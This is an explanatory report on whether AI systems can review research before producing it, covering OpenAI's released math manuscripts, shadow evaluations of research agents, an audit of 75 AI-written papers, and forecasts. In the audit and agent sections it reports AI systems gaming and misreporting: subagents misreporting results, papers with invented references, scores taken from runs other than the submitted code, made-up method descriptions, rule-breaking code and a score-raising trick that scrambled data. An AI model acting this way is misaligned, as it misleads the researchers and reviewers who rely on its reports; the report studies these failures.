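On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls them a broad range of new results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the independent advisory group it consulted has not endorsed the findings.

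About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that some of the others could have problems. It estimated that each result took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check each manuscript, checking them all would take about 14 years of full-time work.

Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. It revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit by OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. According to a company representative cited by Fakti.bg, about half of the results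 were released without full verification.

At the end of November, Infobae still counted only three withdrawals. Together with the 14 revisions, that is 2.4% of the manuscripts, but the figure is a minimum because some manuscripts with no reported error may not have been read closely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help reviewers estimate how often the model is wrong.

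Little of the outside work on the release has checked whether its results are correct. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 families for new lemmas and methods, but left their validity for later and did not run any of the Lean code. Some experts couldn't understand the work well enough to judge it. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. When the same mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, its answer described the result as a "serious hallucination" that needed a complete expert audit. Without that audit, nobody can tell whether the model was right to reject the result.

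More results arrived before mathematicians could work through these. On 26 October OpenAI claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (a widely held assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems), and a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it.

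The release therefore shows that more manuscripts are being produced than reviewed, whatever share of them turns out to be right. It is weaker evidence that AI systems can't review such work. AI reviewers could in principle read all 722 manuscripts in days, as they did with nearly 23,000 conference papers at AAAI-26, but mathematicians don't yet know how far to trust an AI reviewer that finds nothing wrong.

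### From proofs to experiments

The gap between claim and artefact exists in empirical research too. A script can run without errors but use a different statistical test or exclude different patients from those the paper describes. A simulation can converge on the right answer for the wrong boundary conditions. Eigner and colleagues argue that someone has to compare each check with the claim it is supposed to support, and that agreement between two AI systems doesn't help if both misread the claim in the same way.

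But empirical research has no equivalent of the kernel. Software can confirm that an average follows from a table of measurements, but it can't confirm that the instrument worked or that the sample was representative. An experiment on an open question also comes without the marking scheme and reference solution that graders had on ProofBench.

Production may also be slower in fields that need physical experiments. An experiment on mice can't go faster than the animals' biology allows, so a laboratory can't produce 722 results at three hours each. Research that runs entirely on computers, including much of machine learning, has no such limit and could produce results faster than reviewers can check them, as has happened in mathematics.

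Errors may also do more damage outside mathematics. All eleven preprints that OSVerify examined contained mistakes, but their main conclusions still held, because mathematicians can often repair a faulty proof of a true theorem by finding another argument. If a clinical trial lacks a proper control group, researchers have to run it again, because rewriting the paper can't fix the problem.

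## How far have AI systems come in producing research?

Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to decide what evidence would answer a question and when they have enough of it. Announcements that AI can now do research often don't distinguish between improving a fixed metric, writing a paper that passes peer review, and answering an open question, even though these tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

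### Improving a fixed metric

In a metric task, people do much of the research in advance by choosing the problem and writing the program that scores each attempt. The AI system then searches for a higher score. AI agents are already very good at this. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several evaluations in which agents beat human experts, including one on training a small language model faster.

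Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, ran five autonomous research systems on five problems in computer systems, such as cutting the cost of sending data across cloud networks. Human experts had published a solution to each problem. The best of three AI runs matched or beat the experts' solution in 21 of 25 cases. The paper's text gives the figure as 25 of 25, but its results table shows four exceptions.

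A high score doesn't always mean the system has solved the problem. One task was to rearrange a data table so that a language model could reuse more of its earlier computation. One system's program moved values from one column to another, which raised the score but scrambled the data.

### What one accepted paper shows

Peer review seems to be a harder test, since no program can grade a whole paper. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three manuscripts by its system AI Scientist-v2 for double-blind review at an ICLR conference workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. That May, the company Intology announced that the main ACL conference, a leading venue for research on language processing, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and answer the referees.

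These were notable results at the time, but one acceptance is weak evidence of how often a system produces good research. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance, and can announce it without mentioning the rejections. The attempts are also cheap. *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field by Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), reports that the original AI Scientist wrote papers for about $15 each. At that price, 20 would cost about $300.

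Sakana did report how many manuscripts it submitted, which makes its result easier to interpret. But even a system with a 10% acceptance rate would have a 27% chance of getting at least one of three papers accepted. Chance also affects each decision, as the NeurIPS experiments with two committees showed.

Many developers don't give enough information for readers to make this correction. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (*Autonomous Research Agents*, 2026) examined the public record of 24 research systems and found that developers had disclosed how they selected their reported results for only 16. That count is approximate, because when a second person labelled a sample of ten systems from their abstracts, the two labellers agreed on this point only 60% of the time.

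Kong and colleagues, who surveyed work up to June 2026, conclude that fully automated systems do not yet consistently meet the standard of major conferences.

### Two open questions and their human authors

Kirgis and colleagues used a more direct test, which they call a shadow evaluation. An AI agent tries to answer the central question of a strong paper that isn't public yet, and the paper's authors grade the result like a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have already spent months on the question.

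They used two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper asked whether researchers can measure and control a language model's character traits as positions in a "trait space" by changing the model's parameters. The TabPFN paper concerned models that make predictions from tables of data. It asked for a detector that would raise an alarm when such a model became less accurate on new data, but not every time the data changed harmlessly. The authors wrote the questions for the agents without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

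An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 in API credits for using the model, separate credits for running experiments, its own virtual computer and full access to the web. It could also delegate work to subagents, other instances of the model with their own instructions. The researchers added the sixth day after both agents had submitted papers that their own reviewers still rejected. They also fixed a bug in the agent software and asked for more readable rewrites.

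The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas paper | TabPFN paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Grader's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

The TabPFN grader's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none of them did the job, and concluded that no such signal could work. The Personas grader called the experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Both graders found the writing very hard to follow. The papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, which would have been enough for the conference to reject them without review.

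The agents did much better at engineering. They searched the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments and checks. Before the test, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the only technical problem the agents couldn't solve was the bug that the researchers fixed. Both graders said that the agents' first hypotheses were similar to their own early ideas. The Personas agent also found that training a model on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly, which its grader considered significant.

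The researchers found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results to make their papers look better. Subagents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught every case.

### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what a publishable paper needs. They abandoned ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented these weak negative results as findings.
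- They lacked creativity when an experiment went badly. They narrowed their claims or added caveats when they needed a stronger test or a new way to frame the question.
- They did not start again. The TabPFN agent gave up on six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction after that, although it had several days left.
- They managed time and money badly. The Personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their API credits unspent.
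- They lost track of instructions. Both acknowledged the rules about exploration and later ignored them, and only one used the paid review that the researchers had bought for each.

Some of the researchers think the agents responded poorly to failure because they lacked creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early conclusion. The task may also have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agents no way to report failure.

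The team repeated the TabPFN test with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's software for running agents, to find out whether the agent software had caused the failures. This agent found a real dataset whose contents had shifted over time or place, while the Claude agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. Otherwise it failed in much the same ways. It ran experiments too small to settle the question, made no new contribution and submitted badly formatted figures. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly 100 hours unused. Kirgis and colleagues give no scores from the original authors for this paper.

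Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely to be imminent, and say this could have affected the design and interpretation. Six days is also far less time than the authors spent, but a lack of time or money is unlikely to explain the results, because both Claude agents stopped with much of both left.

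The strongest models of autumn 2026 are newer than the ones in these tests. Kirgis and colleagues plan a follow-up on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. They left Fable 5 out of the main test because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

AI companies report faster progress, but they are describing their own models. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI's 81-page report on GPT-5.6's capabilities and safety doesn't mention this. Anthropic cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. A language model judges which sessions succeed, so this measure of production depends on how well an AI can review. Neither claim conflicts with the rejected papers, since an agent can save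 a researcher weeks of engineering without being able to choose the experiments.

### What the AI reviewers noticed

The same test provides some of the most direct evidence on whether AI systems can review research before they can produce it, because four AI reviewers read the drafts throughout both projects. One was a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, and the other three were outside reviewing tools. The subagent never recommended acceptance and made many of the same criticisms as the human graders.

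| Paper | Human grader's criticism | Subagent's criticism of the final draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personas | The five main traits look hand-picked. | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case. |
| Personas | Counting words typical of a trait is a weak and possibly circular measure. | It is unclear how a fixed list of words measures verbosity and not topic. |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals can't show that no signal works. | Six failed statistics don't establish that there is no advantage. |
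| TabPFN | The proposed test mostly repeats earlier methods. | The method is off the shelf and largely confirms what people already believed. |

Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign of a generator-verifier gap in AI research, meaning that AI systems are better at recognizing good research than at producing it. The main reason for doubt, which they also give, is that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have reached the same verdicts. The test can't show how often these reviewers would reject a good paper.

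The matching criticisms are somewhat stronger evidence than the verdicts, because a reviewer could reject every paper without naming the right faults. But a reviewer that lists enough faults will probably include some of the right ones. A simple way to learn more would be to run the same reviewers on the human authors' papers, which answer the same questions and are presumably much better.

The AI reviews also listed the faults that the human graders considered most damaging alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. Scientists who rated AI reviews of published papers noticed the same difficulty with weighing faults. The subagent was also too generous. It mostly returned "Weak Reject" for papers that the human graders rejected outright, and Kirgis and colleagues think harsher verdicts might have persuaded the agents to change direction.

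The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside AI tool, recommended accepting bad early drafts that the other tools criticised heavily. Both agents gave its favourable verdict too much weight and mentioned it in their final reports. An agent that can consult several reviewers and rely on the most favourable review has much the same advantage as an agent that keeps resubmitting until a reviewer accepts. A laboratory using several AI reviewers would therefore need to decide in advance how to combine their verdicts.

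But better reviews might not have been enough. The agents already had criticisms of the papers' central faults, and they responded by hedging their claims until the papers made clear how little the agents had shown. The TabPFN grader praised the paper's frank discussion of its limitations and still gave it the lowest possible score.

### An audit of 75 AI-written papers

The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied most closely reported their results honestly, but other systems often haven't. Meng and colleagues, at Google, audited the papers from their five systems, with three papers per system on each of five problems. All the systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit checked whether:

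- the reported score could be reproduced by running the submitted code
- the code followed the rules of the task
- every work in the bibliography existed
- the code did what the paper's method section described

| System | Scores reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
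| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

Only 25 of the 60 papers from systems other than ScientistOne described a method that matched their code. AutoResearchClaw did worst on this check because it writes its code and its paper in separate stages. The writing stage has no information about how the program works, so it makes up a plausible description. In four papers by AI Scientist-v2, the writing stage reported the best score from several experiments, although the submitted code came from a different one. In one of these papers, the code scored 22.79 and the paper reported 25.39. A DeepScientist paper treated a metric that should be minimised as one to maximise, which made the worst result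 look like the best.

Meng and colleagues built ScientistOne, the system that did best, and designed it to meet the standard the audit was based on, so the comparison is weak evidence of which system does the best research. It is also unfair to AI Scientist-v2 on two of the four checks, because that system was designed for machine learning experiments and had to be adapted to these tasks. The adaptation led it to tune its programs in ways that broke the rules and left extra code in its submissions. Some of AutoResearchClaw's scores failed to reproduce because helper files were missing when the auditors reran its programs. The invented references and flattering scores are harder to excuse.

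Language models did much of the auditing. People confirmed every problem that the first three checks flagged, but they reviewed only a sample of the judgements about whether methods matched code. The models could also miss violations. Only two of five model judges flagged a DeepScientist program that used the column trick described above, too few for the audit to count it.

ScientistOne avoided most of the faults that the audit looks for by checking details as it produced a paper. Checking details is the reviewing skill at which AI systems are best, so this is the most useful result for judging whether reviewing will come before producing. The system takes its references from a scholarly database instead of the model's memory, and it ties factual claims in a draft to a source such as a line in the experiment log. A separate stage then compares the claims with their sources, and the system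 corrects or removes any that don't match. Of 639 numerical claims in its papers, 627 matched the log entry they cited, and most of the 12 mismatches were false alarms.

This checking did not make the research good. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer, which also runs on Gemini 3.1 Pro, accepted six of ScientistOne's 15 papers and three of the 60 from the other four systems. It gave all five systems much higher marks for clarity (2.5 to 3.1 out of 4) than for soundness (1.1 to 2.3). Its most frequent complaints were that the papers lacked comparisons with published methods and tested stand-in measures instead of a complete system. ScientistOne's three papers on one problem scored 1, 3 and 8 out of 10, partly because some contained exaggerated claims, such as calling a result "near-optimal", that the checking stage missed. These are one AI reviewer's opinions, and no human experts graded the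 papers.

ScientistOne's checks also missed a factual error in one of its papers. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the submitted program was an ordinary routing method that never called a language model.

### Does production outpace verification?

In a survey first published in May 2026, Kong and colleagues argue that AI systems can produce research-like output faster than they can show that it is correct and meaningful. They cite studies in which AI-generated ideas looked promising until someone tried them, code ran but carried out the wrong algorithm, and authors' replies to referees promised changes that never appeared. The studies in the survey each use their own measure, so it doesn't provide comparable rates of production and verification.

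AI systems can already write reviews much faster and more cheaply than they write papers, so the claim is wrong if it is about volume. FARS, one system in the survey, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, or one every 2.3 hours. The AAAI-26 system reviewed a whole conference's papers in less than a day, each for a small fraction of the $15 that an AI Scientist paper cost. But reviews that people can trust without checking them are scarce.

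Ding and colleagues provide a partial test of whether people can check the output. Of the 24 systems they examined, 20 (83%) released code, but only nine (38%) released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. Only nine reported any method of checking whether their results were new. Nine fed their results back into the next round of research, but only one of these used an outside measurement to decide what to try next. That system, a materials laboratory described in 2020, was older than the language-model agents.

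These figures support the survey's claim about common practice, but they measure what developers disclose, not how often their systems are wrong. The sample also includes a few systems from chemistry and materials science, but the share that released logs was similar (42%) without them.

The ScientistOne audit suggests that part of this gap comes from neglect rather than a limit of AI. Developers can stop a system from inventing references by making it look them up, and can compare reported scores with logs, but they had left these checks out of several otherwise capable systems. No similar remedy exists yet for deciding whether a dataset is adequate or a finding matters, so the survey's claim is more convincing for those judgments.

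### The parts of production that lag

AI systems seem to have similar strengths and weaknesses in producing and reviewing research. AI agents can write code, run experiments and fix what breaks, and AI reviewers are good at checking numbers, equations and code. In both cases, running a program or consulting a source quickly shows whether the work is right. Agents are poor at deciding which data would convince an expert and when a result is good enough to publish. AI reviewers also struggle to decide which faults matter and what standard to apply. A model that can't tell a fatal flaw from a minor one will struggle both to judge a paper and to decide what to fix in its own.

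A reviewer can object that an experiment is too small or that the traits are hand-picked without designing a better study, but the agents had to design one and couldn't. This is the best reason in these results to think that recognition is ahead of production in machine learning research, as meaning (b) requires, but the evidence comes from very few papers, none of them good.

The lag may be smaller for questions that an argument can settle. Kulkarni (2026), in *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II*, describes Algorithmist, a system in which some agents develop algorithms and proofs and revise them in response to reviews by other agents. The reviewers check for correctness, novelty and agreement between the proof and the code. Kulkarni reports that the system found a better way to release common phrases from private text, which improved results by 5–84% on four datasets while keeping the privacy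 guarantee. It also found a flaw in the proof behind a published privacy algorithm and gave a three-item counterexample.

This is a developer's report on his own system, and no proof assistant has checked the proofs. Kulkarni says they need the same expert review as any other paper. But the report shows what may have been missing from the tests by Kirgis and colleagues. When a reviewer finds a gap in a proof, the producer knows fairly precisely what to repair, whereas an objection that a dataset is unconvincing leaves the producer to work out what would be convincing, which is a matter of research taste.

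## What do forecasters expect to come first?

Very few forecasters have said when AI will be able to review research. Most forecasts that give dates are about producing research or about general ability, and they are relevant to reviewing only because a complete researcher also has to judge its own work. Forecasters who distinguish easily checked work from judgement mostly expect judgement to come later.

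### Forecasts that mention reviewing

The clearest forecast about both abilities dates from 2023. Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* sorted tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them. It listed reviewing a scientific paper and running an experiment as one-day tasks, and making a new scientific discovery as a one-month task. Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, expected AI to master short tasks first, because staying coherent is harder on longer tasks and training on them takes more computing power and time. So he expected reviewing to come before discovery because it is quicker, unlike the search argument, which gives a different reason. His reasoning would not apply to a review that required repeating a month of experiments.

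Ngo thought it more likely than not that AI would outperform most peer reviewers by the end of 2025. He expected the best humans to remain better at scientific breakthroughs, including new theorems. This is a reviewer-first forecast under meaning (a), but it sets a lower standard for reviewing than for research, because it compares AI with most reviewers but with the best scientists. Both predictions could be right even if AI overtook the typical reviewer and the typical researcher at the same time.

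Traders on the prediction market Manifold bet play money on the first part. In August 2025, they put the probability at 73% in *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*. The market's creator planned to ask Ngo in January 2026 whether AI had beaten the median reviewer at a recent ICLR conference, both in blind comparisons of reviews and at spotting important errors. If Ngo thought AI had done only one of these, the market would pay out at 50%. The price is a weak guide to informed opinion, partly because the creator had bet heavily on yes. He promised to sell if he had to decide the outcome himself and the price was still far from 0% or 100%.

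The traders also disagreed about what it means to beat a reviewer. One compared peer review to screening luggage for bombs. A detector that always reports "no bomb" is right about nearly every bag, and an AI reviewer could similarly do well on most papers but miss the few with a fatal flaw. The creator replied that whether AI could catch those flaws was probably the more important question, but that Ngo had written about ordinary reviewers and ordinary papers. Others thought ordinary reviewers set a low bar, and Wilder's experience as an area chair at NeurIPS supports them. *What's next for machine learning peer review?* reports that most reviews there were not particularly helpful in deciding whether to accept a paper.

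Later studies support the first half of the bet better than the second. GPT-5.2's reviews compared well with those of the best human referees, but the main tests with planted errors didn't include human reviewers.

Other predictions about AI reviewing are vaguer. Kohane, in *A Singular Disruption of Scientific Publishing*, expects AI to spread rapidly in journal reviewing and to write better reviews. *Scientific publication* predicts that research institutes will pay for AI tools that review their members' preprints. Spichak, a journalist at the medical publisher JMIR, found that researchers expect AI to support but not fully replace them. These predictions are mostly about adoption, and a journal with too many submissions might adopt an AI reviewer long before anyone had shown that it was reliable.

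*2025 in AI predictions* collects dozens of predictions made that year about coding, robots, mathematics, jobs and general intelligence, but none about reviewing research. This suggests that forecasters rarely consider reviewing, though the collection is a convenience sample and may have missed some predictions about it.

### Greenblatt's 2026 update

Forecasts of when AI will produce research also partly show when forecasters expect it to be able to judge research. Someone who expects a complete AI researcher by 2031 must also expect it to recognise its own bad ideas and flawed experiments by then. But a reviewer that others rely on may have to meet a stricter standard.

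Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is one of the most useful here because he treats judgement separately. In a Redwood Research post from spring 2026, he raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to about 26%. He counts the work as fully automated if firing all the human researchers would slow progress by only about 5%.

One of his main reasons was AI's success on large software projects that are easy and cheap to check and don't require new ideas. He estimated that AI's time horizon on these projects was between one month and several years. Time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. His estimate was about 20 times the time horizon on the standard tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, whereas he had expected it to be about four times.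 He predicted that the horizon on these projects would reach years to decades by the end of 2026. For a 90% success rate, he expected only hours or days.

Greenblatt attributes the difference to the AI system's ability to check its own work as it goes. It writes a set of tests, runs them, fixes whatever fails and repeats, so a bad decision rarely ruins the project. He distinguishes these projects from tasks that developers can check during training but the AI system can't easily check for itself, and from tasks that are hard for anyone to check. He thinks performance drops most between the first two groups. If so, AI systems do best at production when they can judge much of their work by running tests, and training on checkable answers is only part of the reason.

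A commenter on the Redwood Research post suggested another explanation, that these projects are easy to split into pieces and delegate. The commenter expected less impressive results on work that would be hard to divide among a huge team of people who each know little about the whole. Checking a paper's references and equations is much easier to split up than deciding whether its faults add up to a rejection.

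Greenblatt writes that AI systems' taste and judgement are improving "substantially slower" than their general ability to carry out tasks. One possible reason he gives is that taste and judgement come mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text, which may be advancing two to three times more slowly than AI overall. He thought AI systems were at least several years from matching the taste of the best human experts at the current rate, though he expected pretraining to speed up in 2026.

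His own attempts to automate small safety research projects had the same problem. The agents could do work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks, but their biggest weakness was making poor choices or thinking something was good when it wasn't. The second is a failure of reviewing. He often compensated by having the agents work much more thoroughly, which meant more low-value work.

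His forecast for full automation is therefore largely a forecast of when AI's judgement will catch up, although he doesn't put it that way. But he is writing about judgement during research and gives no date for AI that can review other people's papers.

### Other forecasts of production

Several other forecasts give dates or probabilities for AI research. *2025 in AI predictions* includes results from a model by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* reports OpenAI's target and a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute. Prediction sites also host relevant questions, including Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* and Manifold's *Will AI outperform the best human expert on machine learning R&D?* and *Will AI Research Be Mostly Autonomous By June 1 2027?*. The last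 column of the table is inferred, not stated by the forecasters.

| Forecast | Date or probability | What it implies about judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, 2025: an automated coder, then a superhuman AI researcher | May 2031, then March 2032 | It lags coding by up to ten months |
| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) | It has to keep pace, at least for judging the system's own work |
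| METR and the Forecasting Research Institute: AI research three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (experts), 8% (superforecasters) | Nothing, since faster coding might be enough |
| Metaculus, June 2026: a paper with an AI author at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR before 2028 | 63% | Very little, since one acceptance may be luck |
| Manifold, May 2026: AI beats the best human on RE-Bench before 2027 | 84% | Nothing, since the benchmark does the scoring |
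| Manifold, March 2026: AI research mostly autonomous by June 2027 | 11% | It may lag, but so may other things |

The AI Futures Project treats automating coding and automating research taste as separate steps. In 2025, AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined the first milestone as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The dates in the table come from a later version of the model, with every input set to the median estimate of Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters. The project has since updated its timelines, so the dates matter less than the order. The gap between the two steps is short partly because the group expects automated coding to speed up AI research, including the research that would improve taste.

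OpenAI still had its March 2028 target in September 2026, but a target doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks success is. Greenblatt gives a 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, which suggests he thinks OpenAI is unlikely to meet its target, if both mean the same thing by automation. The survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked about overall speed, so its respondents may have had quite different views about judgement. Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) were less than half as confident as the experts. The institute's separate expert panel, LEAP, predicted in 2025 that the share of working hours assisted by AI would rise from 2% to 18% by 2030, but that measure doesn't distinguish doing work from checking it either.

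The forecasts in the table's two Manifold markets depend heavily on the task. The 84% market is about RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks with a score to improve. In the 11% market, three judges look at the top 20 AI papers from December 2026 and decide whether an agent did most of the work from a single high-level goal, including forming the hypothesis and designing the experiments. Some of the gap is probably because choosing good questions and experiments is hard. But the second figure might also be low because human researchers could keep control of their best projects even if they didn't have to, and because the market's creator has bet $1,000 on no. In February 2026, Manifold traders gave a 60% chance that more than one top machine learning conference would accept an AI-generated paper by 2027, and 72% by 2028. So they thought AI could probably get papers accepted well before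 it ran most leading research.

### Why the gap between two dates can mislead

Greenblatt warns that when each step has a small chance of taking very long, subtracting one forecast date from another overstates how long judgement will lag.

Suppose a first milestone takes 1, 2 or 10 years, each with equal probability, and a second takes another 1, 2 or 10 years. The median wait for each step is two years, but the median time until both have happened is 11 years, because a 10-year wait at either step puts the second milestone at least 11 years away. Subtracting the first milestone's median date from the second's therefore gives nine years, although the median gap between them is two.

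Greenblatt's own forecasts have a smaller version of this difference. His median date for AI research parity, when a company would rather lose all its human AI researchers than go back to the AI of 2020, was early 2031. (The forecaster Ajeya Cotra's median for a comparable milestone was early 2030.) His median date for AI that beats top experts in every important field of research that people can do remotely was about three and a half years later. But if parity comes before 2035, he expects a gap of only about 1.75 years.

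### Forecasting one field at a time

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* predicts that AI will make most capabilities research (work on making AI more capable) ten times as fast before it does the same for safety research. The forecaster rated five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as task length and how much the work depends on new insights. The weighted average was 6.45 for capabilities research and 5.21 for safety research.

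Most of that difference comes from feedback quality, meaning how easily researchers can tell whether they have succeeded. Capabilities research averages 7.5 on this factor, and safety research averages 3.4. If this factor is left out, the weighted averages are 6.0 and 5.9. The forecast therefore implies that AI systems will take longer to produce research where the results are hard to judge, but it doesn't include a separate estimate for AI reviewers.

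The forecaster spent about a week on the model and calls its conclusions highly uncertain. The ratings combine the judgements of one person and three AI systems. A commenter argued that future AI systems may do well on tasks that take hours but fail on ones that take months. That could slow capabilities research more than the parts of safety research that can use shorter tasks, because in capabilities research, measuring the ability of an AI that works for a week takes a week.

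### Steady progress on one replication

Forecasters who rely on everyday experience with AI may also underestimate how fast it is improving at work that is hard to check. If every new model's research ideas are unusable, the models can seem not to be improving, even when each generation gets closer to being useful. One example is the replication test mentioned earlier, which gave 12 OpenAI models the same piece of research to reproduce.

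The experiment came from a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei on using debate to supervise AI. In it, a small neural network has to identify a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two players take turns choosing which pixels the network sees, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. To reproduce the experiment, a model had to write code that trained the network and played the game, including the search method the players use to plan their moves. The person running the test listed 14 requirements for a correct version and gave each model three attempts.

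- GPT-3 soon got lost. GPT-3.5 set up the digit classifier correctly but then failed in other ways, such as not training it on a few pixels.
- GPT-4 built neither half correctly, and GPT-4 Turbo often left placeholders where the hard parts should have been.
- o1 was the first to build a genuine version of the search and the debate, in one of its three attempts.
- GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but had subtle errors. In one case, a missing minus sign made the two players cooperate instead of compete.
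- From GPT-5 onwards most attempts largely reproduced the experiment, and all three of GPT-5.6's did.

The ability seemed to appear suddenly with GPT-5 when it was judged as pass or fail, but counting the requirements met showed progress starting years earlier with GPT-3.5. The same could happen with reviewing. In one of the ICLR tests, an AI reviewer accepted nearly every paper, so it would look useless if people counted only its verdicts, even though its scores ranked the papers well.

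The example covers only one task, and its author could list the requirements because the original researchers had already worked out what to do. Nobody can write a similar list for whether an open question is worth asking, so partial progress in taste is much harder to measure. The count also gives every requirement the same weight, although a single wrong sign can make the whole experiment meaningless. The test shows that steady progress can be hidden, but it can't show that judgement is improving.

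### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over to judgement?

Forecasters broadly agree that AI is improving fastest on work that is easy to check. They disagree about how much this progress improves AI's judgement on work that is harder to check. If it helps a lot, the gap between AI systems that produce research and those that review it may stay small.

In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt argued that the skills do carry over. He thought the tasks developers train models on already differed a lot from the work people use them for, and he struggled to name a kind of intellectual work in which AI hadn't improved greatly since GPT-4. He said AI systems could already match mediocre machine learning researchers, although mediocre researchers aren't very useful. He thought the hardest part of AI research to check was deciding how to run large experiments, because developers get only a few tries,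 but he expected training on smaller experiments to help enough even there.

Patel suspected that progress had depended more on data from human experts. In his experience, very intelligent people aren't effective in fields they don't know well. He also doubted that developers could build training tasks for work such as running a business, where success takes a long time to show. Some researchers make a similar argument about research taste. They doubt that AI judges or human ratings can replace waiting to see how much an idea matters, because even peer reviewers often can't predict that.

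Broad improvement since GPT-4 is weak evidence that skills carry over, because newer models also had more computing power and better data, including data on work that is hard to check. Greenblatt's own post says that taste doesn't currently carry over very well between fields. The evidence on reviewing is also mixed. Practice solving mathematics problems improved the verdicts of the largest of three small models, but the newest frontier models focus more on faults in the appendix than older ones did.

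Several observations over the next year could favour one side or the other:

- **The ratio between time horizons.** If the 20-fold ratio that Greenblatt estimated shrinks, that would suggest that other skills are catching up. If it grows, judgement is probably falling further behind. Meeting his prediction of a horizon of years to decades wouldn't settle much by itself, because sceptics also expect rapid progress on those projects.
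- **Large projects that are easy to check but hard to divide.** Greenblatt gives software with many processes running at once as an example of work that is hard to build piece by piece. Success there would count against the commenter's view that AI systems mainly benefit from being able to delegate.
- **Repeated tests on unpublished research questions.** Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models in this way. Agents that drop a failing approach and design a more convincing experiment would support Greenblatt. Better code with the same weak experiments would support Patel.
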